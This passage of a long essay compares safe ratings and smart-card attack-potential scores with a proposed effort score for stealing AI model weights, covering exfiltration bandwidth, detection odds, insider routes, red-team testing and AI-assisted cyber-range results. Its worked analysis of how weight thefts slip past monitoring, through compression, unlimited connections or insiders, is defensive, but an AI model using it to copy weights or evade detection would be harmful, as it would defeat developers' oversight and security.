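While a policy is running, the insurer bears much of the risk, because it has agreed to a limit based on the old grade. It can try to change the limit at renewal. If it treated every Grade III business safe without T2 as Grade II, the German limit with an alarm would fall from €200,000 to €100,000. The owner would have to remove half the contents, buy another safe or carry the extra risk. The maker, which chose how much resistance to build in above the minimum, would lose nothing on the safes it had already sold and might sell new ones.

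Insurers probably won't cut limits just because a test has changed. Customers dislike paying for a new safe when the old one still works, and the first insurer to cut limits may lose them to a competitor. Insurers are more likely to act after a series of claims, so an outdated rating for a high-grade strongroom could go unnoticed until one very large loss.

Owners who want to know more can ask for an expert opinion. VdS says experts can sometimes assess an old product from the industry's archives if the design data are still available. This costs less than breaking into the safe, but it can't reveal poor workmanship in that particular safe.

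Strongrooms are often too expensive to replace, so Germany developed a way to strengthen old ones. Makers supplied tested panels rated at 400, 800 or 1,200 WE, the older German resistance units, for use with existing walls at least 500 mm thick. The panels could also protect against core drills, with a separate resistance of 8,000 WE, or against explosives.

| Old strongroom | With 400 WE panels | With 800 WE panels | With 1,200 WE panels |
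|---|---|---|---|
| LT 0 | About 2,000 WE | About 2,400 WE | About 2,800 WE |
| T 1 | About 2,400 WE | About 2,800 WE | – |
| T 2 | About 2,800 WE | – | – |

The totals match the minimum scores for the three levels of vault that Germany introduced in 1985. The old walls alone would therefore be worth about 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400 WE. But nobody had tested those walls when they were built, and VdS says the result has to be established case by case. The owner also has to replace the door with one of the right level, since burglars would otherwise attack the door. For strongrooms built without following even the old recommendations, VdS considers it usually more practical to build a new strongroom inside the old one.

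## Scoring the effort to break a secure chip

In computing, the closest counterpart to the resistance unit is attack potential, a points score for the effort needed to break a product. It comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products. A laboratory attacks the product, a certification body reviews the laboratory's findings, and the maker can then advertise the certificate. Like a safe, the chip in a bank card or passport has to protect its contents without any help, because a thief can take it home and try to extract its secret keys.

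### Points and thresholds

Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators score five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Levels, from easiest to hardest | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less, up to more than six months | 0 to 19 |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, experts in several fields | 0, 3, 6, 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 3, 7, 11 |
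| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, easy, moderate, difficult | 0, 1, 4, 10 |
| Equipment | Standard, specialised, bespoke, several kinds of bespoke | 0, 4, 7, 9 |

Up to a week of work counts for 1 point, up to a month for 4 and up to six months for 17. Restricted knowledge is information that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is information that only a few individuals have.

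In the methodology's simple example, users of a network choose a code of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible codes in the worst case. An attacker can try about 60 an hour, so finding the right one takes 42 hours on average. A layman with ordinary equipment could do this within days, and the attack scores 1 point, or 2 if the table's point for easy access is included. The product fails either way, because even the lowest level requires 10 points.

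Smart cards have different points and higher thresholds, listed in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Attackers the product must resist | Level of vulnerability testing (AVA_VAN) | Minimum, general | Minimum, smart cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 and 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 3 | 14 | 21 |
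| Moderate | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| High | 5 | 25 | 31 |

As with safes, the lowest-scoring successful attack decides the result. One attack worth 30 points is enough to fail a smart card at the top level, however well the card resists all other attacks.

Smart card evaluators score the work of finding an attack and the work of repeating it on another card, then add the two scores.

| Factor | Levels, from easiest to hardest | Finding | Repeating |
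|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour, a day, a week, a month; over a month; over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, experts in several fields | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Cards needed | Under 10, 30, 100; over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
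| Equipment | None, standard, specialised, bespoke, several kinds of bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

In one of ENISA's invented examples, a proficient attacker uses specialised equipment and public information against a vulnerable chip. Finding the attack takes between a week and a month and scores 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 3 for equipment, or 8 points. Repeating it takes less than a week and scores 4, 2 and 4 in the same categories, or 10 points. The total of 18 means the chip resists only Basic attackers. Putting the same chip in a package that is harder to open raises the total to 21, and the hardest package in the examples raises it to 24.

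To reach 31 points, the chip from the first example would have to make the attack harder in several ways. If both stages needed an expert, the total would rise from 18 to 23. If both also needed bespoke equipment, it would rise to 27, and if finding the attack required sensitive design information, it would reach 31.

### How the score compares with resistance units

| Part of the attack | Safe | Smart card |
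|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes × highest tool coefficient | Points for a band of time |
| Equipment | Basic value of every tool, added up | Points for the hardest class of equipment |
| Skill | Part of the basic value | Separate points |
| Confidential design information | No RU, since the team gets the drawings | Up to 9 points for finding an attack |
| Planning the attack | Not counted | Counted as finding the attack |
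| Risk of discovery | Main basis of the tool coefficient | No separate points |

Points for equipment and expertise work much like basic values, because evaluators add them once, however long the attack takes. ENISA sorts equipment mainly by purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. A second machine of the same class normally adds no points, unlike an extra blade in a safe test.

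Time affects a smart card's score very differently from a safe's. Doubling the minutes spent on a safe nearly doubles a high RU score. On a smart card, an attack that takes five months scores only 3 points more than one that takes two months, and so does one that takes five years, unless the evaluators judge it too slow to be useful. An attack lasting eight days scores the same as one lasting 29 days, but 3 points more than one lasting six days. When an attack falls close to the boundary between two time ranges, the general methodology lets evaluators choose a value in between.

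Each step up the time scale, from an hour to a day, a week and a month, represents several times as much work. Adding points is therefore a little like multiplying effort, and a score of 31 may represent far more than twice the effort of a score of 16. Neither document gives a conversion from points to effort, and the Common Criteria methodology warns that its values are "not mathematically proven". An insurer would learn very little from dividing an insured limit by the score, as with euros per RU.

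The general score does include the likelihood of discovery, as part of the window of opportunity. Evaluators can give up to 10 points if long access to the product would increase the risk of detection. They can also rule an attack out, for example if regular patrols would catch the attacker before the work was finished. Under the methodology, this reasoning doesn't apply to a product that attackers can reach over a network.

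For smart cards, ENISA replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards an attacker needs, because it assumes that an attacker who has a card can study it for as long as necessary. Discovery matters only indirectly. An attack that takes a week to extract a lost card's keys isn't practical if the bank deactivates them within days, but an attack that takes a year may still succeed if the card holds a key shared by the whole system. Another ENISA guide, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), keeps the window of opportunity and the number of samples as separate factors.

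Chip tests also take much longer than safe tests. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the top level, and evaluators often estimate how long the rest of an attack would take. To save time, a maker can lend the laboratory samples with some protections switched off. The evaluators score the attack with and without these samples and normally use the lower total. The score with samples includes up to 9 points for the difficulty of obtaining one. The maker can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the maker and the laboratory can't agree.

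### Finding an attack and repeating it

A smart card's score assumes that one attacker finds the weakness and writes instructions, and a different attacker follows them. Unlike the general methodology, ENISA scores the two stages separately, because a bank needs to know how its risk changes once somebody publishes the instructions online. ENISA calls the assumption that attackers pass on instructions a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

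The certificate depends on the total, so cards with the same result can differ greatly in their scores for each stage. Suppose the easiest attack on one type of card scores 28 for finding and 3 for repeating, while the easiest attack on another scores 15 and 16. Both types reach 31 points and pass at the top level. Once the attacks are published, an unskilled person could break a card of the first type in less than a day, while each card of the second type would still take an expert with specialised equipment more than a month.

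Repeating an attack can even score zero. If every card contains the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, nobody needs to attack a second card.

Resistance units mainly measure the effort of repeating an attack, since the test team's planning doesn't count. This makes sense for safes, because a gang that knows the weak point still has to carry its tools to each new safe and cut again. A software weakness may take months to find but only seconds to use again. A rating for files such as AI model weights would therefore need to show both the score for finding a weakness and the score for using it again.

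### Keeping the ratings current

ENISA's guidance lists known attack methods that evaluators must consider, though laboratories can look for other attacks too. A group of chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies compiled the list. The public version describes the attacks only in general terms, and certification bodies hold the details.

A chip's score can fall even if the chip doesn't change. Once a new type of attack is well established, the certification body can decide that evaluators should no longer give points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. If 10 of a chip's 31 points came from that work, its score would drop to 21, which is two levels lower.

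*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the current version of the smart-card guidance binding for evaluations that began on or after 29 December 2025. Evaluations already under way could continue under the old version. A chip maker seeking a new certificate therefore can't choose the older guidance, whereas a safe maker can skip the T2 test.

The certificates also expire. The EU's scheme, EUCC, began to apply on 27 February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) limits a certificate to five years unless a national authority approves longer. For example, the sec-certs database lists an STMicroelectronics chip library whose certificate is valid from 17 July 2026 to 17 July 2031.

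While a certificate is valid, the maker must watch for new weaknesses and, where relevant, calculate the attack potential of each. If attackers at the certified level could exploit a weakness and the maker can't fix it, the certification body has to withdraw the certificate. The body can also ask the original laboratory to reassess an unchanged product against newer threats. If the product passes, the body confirms or extends the certificate; otherwise, it withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

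National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates each year. They choose certificates according to risk, but random selection at that rate would give each one about an 18% chance of being checked over five years.

EUCC has replaced the national schemes. They have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC*, a post by atsec, a company that runs a certification body and test laboratories. An undated page of the EU register, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, lists 74 certificates, many for chips and smart cards but some for network switches and routers.

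Chips can stay in use after their certificates expire, just as old safes can after a new edition of EN 1143-1 comes out. But ENISA expects card issuers to replace a generation of cards every three to five years, so weak chips should go out of use sooner than weak safes.

### A certified chip that failed

In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Matus Nemec and colleagues reported a flaw in a software library from the German chip maker Infineon. The library generated encryption keys in pairs, one public and one secret. The flaw let an attacker calculate the secret key from the public one, without physical access to the chip. Chips with the flaw had passed Common Criteria evaluations and had been in use since at least 2012.

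Estonia's national identity cards used the library. In November 2017 the government suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them.

The smart-card table gives a rough score for this attack. If finding it took an expert more than a month with specialised computing equipment, that stage scores 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 points. If a proficient person could then break a key in less than a month with many rented computers, repeating it scores 2 + 6 + 4 = 12. The total is 25, well short of the 31 needed at the top level. With enough computers to finish within a week, the total would fall to 23. The evaluators had missed the attack rather than miscalculated its score, just as a safe laboratory can miss a weak point.

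Nemec and colleagues also estimated that the computing needed to break a 1,024-bit key cost $40 to $80, and that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the length used on the Estonian cards, cost $20,000 to $40,000. An owner can compare those sums with the value of what a key protects, which isn't possible with a score of 25 points.

### Security as a price

Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, had proposed measuring security this way in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002). His measure, the "cost to break", is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in a system. To estimate it, a company would offer a reward for a new weakness and raise the reward until somebody claimed it. If nobody claims $50,000 but somebody claims $60,000, the cost of finding the weakness probably lies between the two.

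The estimate depends on skilled people knowing about the offer and preferring the reward to other uses of their time. Lock makers have had the same problem. The London firm founded by Joseph Bramah offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick a lock in its window, and the offer stood for about 60 years. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked the lock after about 50 hours. The unclaimed reward had made the lock look stronger than it was, at least against Hobbs.

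Many software companies now pay bug bounties for reported weaknesses, usually at published rates rather than through a steadily rising offer. In October 2025 Apple announced a top reward of $2 million for the most serious attacks on its devices, with bonuses that could take the total above $5 million. Brokers buy exploits (working methods of attack) and resell them to governments and other customers. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for some iPhone exploits.

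Such prices show roughly what a well-funded attacker might have to pay, and a lasting rise can mean that a product has become harder to break. But an advertised price doesn't show that a sale took place, and it also depends on supply and demand. An exploit for a popular phone may be expensive because many governments want it, while one for an obscure product may be cheap because nobody is buying. In May 2020 the broker Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many.

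### Why insurers don't use these prices as limits

Insurers can't simply turn the price of an exploit into an insured limit, because an attacker can use the same exploit on many victims. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million, each use costs another $10,000, and each victim has data worth $100,000 to the attacker. An attacker with one victim would lose $1.91 million, but would be making a profit by the 23rd victim and would be $7 million ahead after 100. An exploit price of $2 million therefore doesn't make it safe for each customer to hold even $100,000 worth of data.

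Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that an exploit and the weakness behind it survived almost seven years on average after initial discovery. An individual exploit might stop working much sooner, and its price could change several times during a one-year policy.

Reuse is an even bigger problem for the insurer than for a single customer. Burglars can attack only a few safes in one night, but one exploit could affect every customer with the same software within a week. If an insurer gave 1,000 such customers a limit of $2 million each, a single weakness could lead to claims of up to $2 billion.

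The price also applies to a single product, while the insurer covers a whole organisation. A thief who can trick an employee into revealing a password doesn't need the $2 million exploit. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, found that American insurers often based premiums on a customer's revenue or assets, then adjusted them using answers to security questionnaires.

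Attack potential scores don't lead to an insured limit either. Valuable property attracts more determined attackers, but the Common Criteria methodology gives no points for value because owners judge value differently. The developer chooses the level of attacker to resist, and there is no table like VdS's that sets how much money a chip at that level may protect.

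## Scoring the effort to steal AI model weights

Nobody appears to have published a rating that shows an insurer how much effort it would take to steal a developer's model weights. The closest thing is the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and matches each level to a class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the classes.

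| Level | Attackers the store should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

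The time and money in the table describe the attackers' resources. Unlike the minutes in a safe test, which come from attacks on real safes, these figures don't come from attacks on real systems that store weights. The SL3 figures also don't fit insiders, who have far less money and skill than a criminal group but already have access.

The steps between security levels are very wide. The attacker's budget grows a millionfold over the four steps from SL1 to SL5, while the minimum score for a safe or strongroom grows 150-fold over 13 steps. Two stores could both be SL4 even if a $20 million operation could steal the weights from one and it would take a $900 million operation to steal them from the other.

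RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by the attackers a store can "likely" stop, but doesn't give a percentage for "likely". That percentage matters to an insurer. If a store has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt and a state tries five times, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

The report gives rough probabilities for 38 routes that could bring thieves closer to the weights, scoring from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker is to manage each one. But the scores are for an average technology company with SL1 protection, and many of the routes are only one step in a longer theft. An insurer therefore couldn't combine the scores into the chance of a theft from a particular, better-protected store.

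Later work has mostly added detail to the lists of protective measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls for the top level, which RAND considered unachievable in 2024, and sets a target of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including AI developers and data-centre operators, are working on a standard for that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the five levels from weights to the techniques developers use to train models.

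Such lists resemble Germany's pre-1978 construction rules for safes, because an insurer still has to guess how well the whole store would resist a thief.

Developers also make their own commitments. In 2026 OpenAI said it had scaled up testing of its security controls because it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. That threshold measures what the model could do to other people's systems, not the time or money a thief would need to get past OpenAI's own defences.

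### Translating the safe formula

A safe's score is working time multiplied by a tool coefficient, plus the basic value of each tool. Each part of this formula has a rough equivalent for a system that stores model weights.

| Safe test | Weight store |
|---|---|
| Working time | Days the thieves spend inside the developer's systems, including copying |
| Tool coefficient | Chance per day that somebody notices them |
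| Basic value | Cost of exploits, equipment or an insider's help |
| Partial access | Unrestricted use of the model on the developer's own computers |
| Complete access | A working copy outside the developer's control |

The coefficient translates surprisingly well, because it already stands mainly for the risk of discovery. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a theft of weights in a similar way, with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is p, the chance of going unnoticed for n days is:

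(1 − p)ⁿ

The logarithm of this expression is n times a constant, the same form as minutes times a coefficient. A developer could try to measure the daily chance of discovery, whereas a safe coefficient is a committee's judgement.

Basic values are harder to carry over, because the cost of an exploit depends on who is using it. In RAND's example, an attack on a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal group that uses it once pays the full price, while a state agency that uses it on 50 targets pays $10,000 per target and may have spent the money years ago. RAND therefore warns that the cost of an attack from start to finish is a poor guide to what states can do. A score would need separate basic values for attackers who start from nothing and those who already have the tools, much as smart-card evaluators separate finding an attack from repeating it.

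Partial access also needs a new definition for model weights. A burglar who gets one hand into a safe can take some of the banknotes, but half of a weights file is probably worth far less than half as much as the whole file, because the model can't run properly without the rest. Unrestricted use of the model without copying its weights is a closer equivalent to a hand-sized hole in a safe. The thief can do a lot of harm this way, but the developer can stop it by cutting off access, which isn't possible once a copy is running somewhere else.

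### Copying two terabytes through a narrow outlet

Nobody can say in advance how long a break-in will take, but the time needed to copy a large file is simple arithmetic. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a device limits all data leaving the store to 1 megabyte per second:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

RAND's measures for SL4 include hardware-enforced limits of this kind. Their value depends on how closely someone monitors the outgoing data.

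| Chance of discovery per day | Chance of copying for 23 days unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.6% |

Detecting the copying helps only if somebody stops it in time, just as a safe alarm helps only if the guards arrive before the burglars leave. If copying takes 23 days and the developer needs three days to investigate an alert and close the connection, an alert in the last three days comes too late. That leaves 20 days in which detection can stop the theft. With a 5% chance of detection each day, the thieves' chance of getting the whole file rises from 31% to 36%. If copying took two days, any alert would come too late to stop it.

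A fixed daily chance of detection is also a generous assumption. A monitoring system may detect one kind of theft quickly and never detect another. Suppose it can't detect half of all thefts, however long the copying takes, and has a 10% chance each day of detecting the others. The average chance of detection on the first day is 5%, as in the second row of the table, but the thieves' chance of lasting 23 days is 54% instead of 31%.

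Thieves may not need the full 2 terabytes either. *Aggressive Compression* finds that smaller copies take less time to steal and are more likely to escape detection. A copy a quarter of the size would take about six days to steal, and with a 5% chance of detection each day, the theft would have a 74% chance of success. A rating should therefore be based on the smallest copy worth stealing, which may shrink as compression improves.

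The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The size of the business probably explains part of the disagreement. If a model writes each answer at 50 words per second, or roughly 300 bytes per second, 1 megabyte per second is enough for about 3,300 answers at once. That might suit a research model with a few hundred users, but a public service would need many such outlets. Ten of them would have a combined limit of 10 megabytes per second, at which 2 terabytes could leave in little more than two days.

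The 23-day figure also applies only to the connection with the limit. If the store has a second connection with no limit that carries 1 gigabyte per second, the file can leave in 33 minutes. An employee allowed to handle a copy may not need either connection to steal it.

Research on this defence usually excludes such possibilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that the size of the weights and the predictable output of a language model favour the defender, but it assumes that the thief can't send the file out through a developer's laptop or carry off the device that holds it. That assumption is reasonable in a study of one defence, but a rating for the whole store has to include every route the thief could take.

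### A trial score for one store

The parts of the score have different units: preparation costs money, and discovery is a probability. One way to combine them without a committee's weights is to estimate what thieves would spend, on average, for each successful theft:

effort score = (preparation + daily cost × days) ÷ chance of going unnoticed

The table applies this to one imaginary store. The thieves' team costs $10,000 a day, and all the other numbers are invented too.

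| Route | Preparation | Days | Discovery per day | Chance unnoticed | Effort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited connection | $1,000,000 | 23 | 5% | 31% | $4.0 million |
| Second connection, no limit | $1,000,000 | 1 | 5% | 95% | $1.06 million |
| One insider | $300,000 | 1 | 20% | 80% | $0.39 million |

As with a safe, the lowest score counts, so this store scores $0.39 million. It wouldn't qualify for SL3, whose attackers have $1 million to spend.

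Halving the speed of the limited connection would raise the score for that route to about $15 million but leave the store's score unchanged. RAND makes the general point that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Requiring two employees to approve any access to the weights, much like putting two different locks on a safe, would be a better investment here. If each employee costs the thieves $300,000 and has a 20% chance of giving the plan away, the chance of success falls to 64% and the insider route costs $0.95 million, which more than doubles the store's score.

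The formula assumes that thieves who fail can try again with the same odds. But a developer that catches one attempt will probably close the route, so a second would take more effort. The formula also leaves out the risk of prison, which would deter many criminals but few intelligence agencies working from their own country. For both reasons, the score is more likely to be too low than too high, provided the list of routes is complete.

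That condition is harder to meet for model weights than for a safe. A safe has six sides, and its makers know where every bolt is. RAND's report lists 38 routes to stealing weights, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and assumes that others remain unknown.

### Testing a store that keeps changing

A safe's grade applies to every safe of the same design, but each weight store is unique. Its software, staff and permissions may change every week, so a test result soon becomes outdated.

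Strongrooms offer a partial answer, because their doors and walls pass separate tests before assembly on site. Similarly, a laboratory could test a device that limits outgoing data, and an inspector could confirm that every connection out of the store passes through it. But a laboratory can't test a developer's permissions and working habits.

The best reply is to keep attacking the system that holds the real weights. RAND already calls for this from SL3 upwards, using an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the design and code, much as a safe laboratory gets the maker's drawings. At SL4 it also calls for deliberate attempts to extract the weights. To avoid putting the model at risk, the team could steal a decoy file of random numbers as large as the real weights. A bonus for success would give the team a reason to keep looking after the obvious routes had failed.

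How often the team should return depends on how quickly the store changes. Suppose each week's changes have a 1% chance of opening an easier route that nobody notices. The chance that a score is out of date would then be 4% after four weeks, 23% after six months and 41% after a year.

Exercises also have a statistical limit. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten attempts in a row would still fail about one time in 20. Ten attempts with the budgets of RAND's attackers would cost $10 million at SL3, $100 million at SL4 and $10 billion at SL5. An insurer could therefore ask for real tests at SL3 and perhaps a few at SL4, but an SL5 score would have to rest on expert opinion. RAND's experts disagreed most at that end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading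 state.

Resistance to insiders is hard to test at any level. The experts in both RAND studies saw insiders as a major risk, and the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked recruitment, extortion and careless talk above every other threat. That second ranking concerned training techniques, though, which an employee can explain in conversation. Nobody can memorise 2 terabytes of weights, so a thief who recruits an employee still has to get the file out, and limits on copying still help.

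A test team can't lawfully bribe or threaten staff to find out how many would give in. It can instead work with an employee who has agreed to play the insider, and measure how far they get together. This shows what a disloyal employee could take, but the cost of recruiting one remains a guess. Tests of safes avoid the problem because they don't cover keys and codes, which are left to the insurance policy. A weight-store score that excluded insiders would be easier to measure, but it would omit the cheapest route in the trial example.

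The last difficulty is that a thief can copy weights without removing them, so the owner may not notice the theft. Insurers can correct their limits for safes when claims come in, but many thefts of weights might never produce a claim. RAND reports that most advanced attackers stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted also said the public never hears about the vast majority of the major state attacks they know of. An insurer therefore can't treat a year without claims as evidence that the weights are secure.

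If the team copies 20 decoys and the developer notices 15 of the thefts, that also gives a first estimate of the chance of discovery, at least for thefts like the team's. A meter on the outgoing connection provides another check. If only 500 gigabytes left the store in a month, nobody took a full 2-terabyte copy through that connection that month, though a thief might have taken a compressed one. The meter's records are useful only if thieves can't alter them, which may be why RAND wants SL4 stores to protect their logs in hardware.

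### How long a score would stay valid

The human effort needed for an attack is now falling quickly because AI models can do much of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the same attack would take people 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had left a route in for the model to find.

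The next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. It had stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

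| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The target was an ordinary company network rather than one that stored model weights, and the models didn't have to move terabytes over a connection with limited outbound bandwidth.

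The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about the cost of getting in, which is the top half of the effort formula, but almost none about the chance of going unnoticed. Suppose AI cuts preparation and daily costs by 90% on the two network routes in the trial example but doesn't change the cost of insiders. With the two-person rule in place, the store's score would fall from $0.95 million to about $0.11 million, and the second connection would replace insiders as the cheapest route.

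Theft over the limited connection would still take 23 days, and thieves would still have only a 31% chance of going unnoticed. But cheap attacks also weaken this protection because thieves can afford to try more often. With a 31% chance each time, three attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success, unless the developer learns from the earlier attempts and closes the route.

AISI's estimates of how quickly AI hacking ability is improving give a rough idea of how long a money score would stay accurate. They track the length of hacking task, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Nobody has shown that the cost of an attack halves whenever the task length doubles. If it did,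 an attack that costs $1 million today would become cheaper as follows:

| Doubling time | Cost after one year | Cost after five years | Time for cost to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | $350,000 | $5,500 | 27 months |
| 4.7 months | $170,000 | $140 | 16 months |

A tenfold fall equals the gap between the SL4 and SL3 budgets. An EU chip certificate normally lasts at most five years, and by then the original score would be meaningless.

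The decline was more abrupt than even this table suggests. From one generation to the next, OpenAI's models went from never getting into Zero Energy to always getting in. AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An insurer shouldn't put much faith in a forecast of when a score will expire if specialists can be so wrong about a network they built.

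Other evidence suggests that strong defences still matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model had to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. It solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI lower attackers' costs in real incidents since September, though none of the exploited weaknesses was new. A well-run weight store should have fewer known weaknesses than the average company.

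Safeguards on the leading models may protect for only a few months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The Decoder reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones, at a fraction of the cost. AISI cautions that its earlier results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in performance.

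RAND defines its levels by the attackers they must stop, so the protection each level requires increases as attackers become more capable. If one professional with $10,000 can now do what used to take ten people and $1 million, a store of weights needs stronger protection to remain SL2. But the lists of measures for each level don't update automatically, so a developer could follow the 2024 list for SL2 and no longer stop SL2 attackers. Safe grades have the same weakness when burglars' tools improve and the thresholds don't change.

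A sensible score would therefore include a date and name the AI models the test team used. The part based on the cost of breaking in might need renewing every few months, and whenever a much stronger model appears. The part based on copying time could stay valid longer, provided the hardware limit stays in place and nobody finds a way to make a useful copy much smaller.

Cheaper attacks also make a weight store cheaper to test. A developer that could repeat an automated attack for $168 after each week's changes would spend about $8,700 a year, less than the thieves in the trial example spend in a day. A real weight store would probably cost more to test than Zero Energy, and the automated attack would test only the network routes. But it could catch many new gaps within days, so the expensive human teams could concentrate on insiders, the building and the staff who are supposed to notice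 a theft.

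## Putting an insured value on AI model weights

An effort score estimates what thieves would have to spend to steal a developer's weights. To set an insured limit, an insurer also needs to know how much loss a theft would cause. This is simple for cash, because the owner loses what the thief gains, but for weights at least four sums could go into the calculation.

| Sum | When it matters | Who loses or gains |
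|---|---|---|
| Cost of training again | The thief destroys every copy | The developer loses |
| Lost income | Customers switch to somebody who uses the stolen copy | The developer loses |
| Worth to the thief | The stolen copy works | The thief gains |
| Harm to third parties | Somebody misuses the stolen copy | The public loses |

### The cost of training again

Insurers often cover property for what it costs to replace, so they might start with the cost of training the model again. This is the easiest of the four sums to estimate, but most thefts would not cause this loss, because the developer would still have the original weights.

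The cost also depends on what has to be repeated. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. Final runs made up 23% of this kind of spending at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12% at its rival Z.ai, both of which spent far less than OpenAI. A developer that still had its code, data and notes could skip the experiments and repeat only the final run.

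The most expensive single training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the 2023 level, according to a chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. Total spending on computing is much higher. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the computers that serve its customers, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). If half of that went on research and development, and final training runs took 10% to 23% of that half, the final runs for several models would together have cost between $500 million and $1.1 billion that quarter.

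### Lost income

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the same quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $6.75 billion a month.

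A theft puts only a small part of the weights' value at risk, and how much depends on the thief. An intelligence agency that studies the weights in secret takes no customers from the owner. A criminal might sell cheap access to the model, but large companies would probably avoid it for fear of lawsuits. The worst case for the owner is a thief who publishes the weights, because anyone with enough computers could then run the same model.

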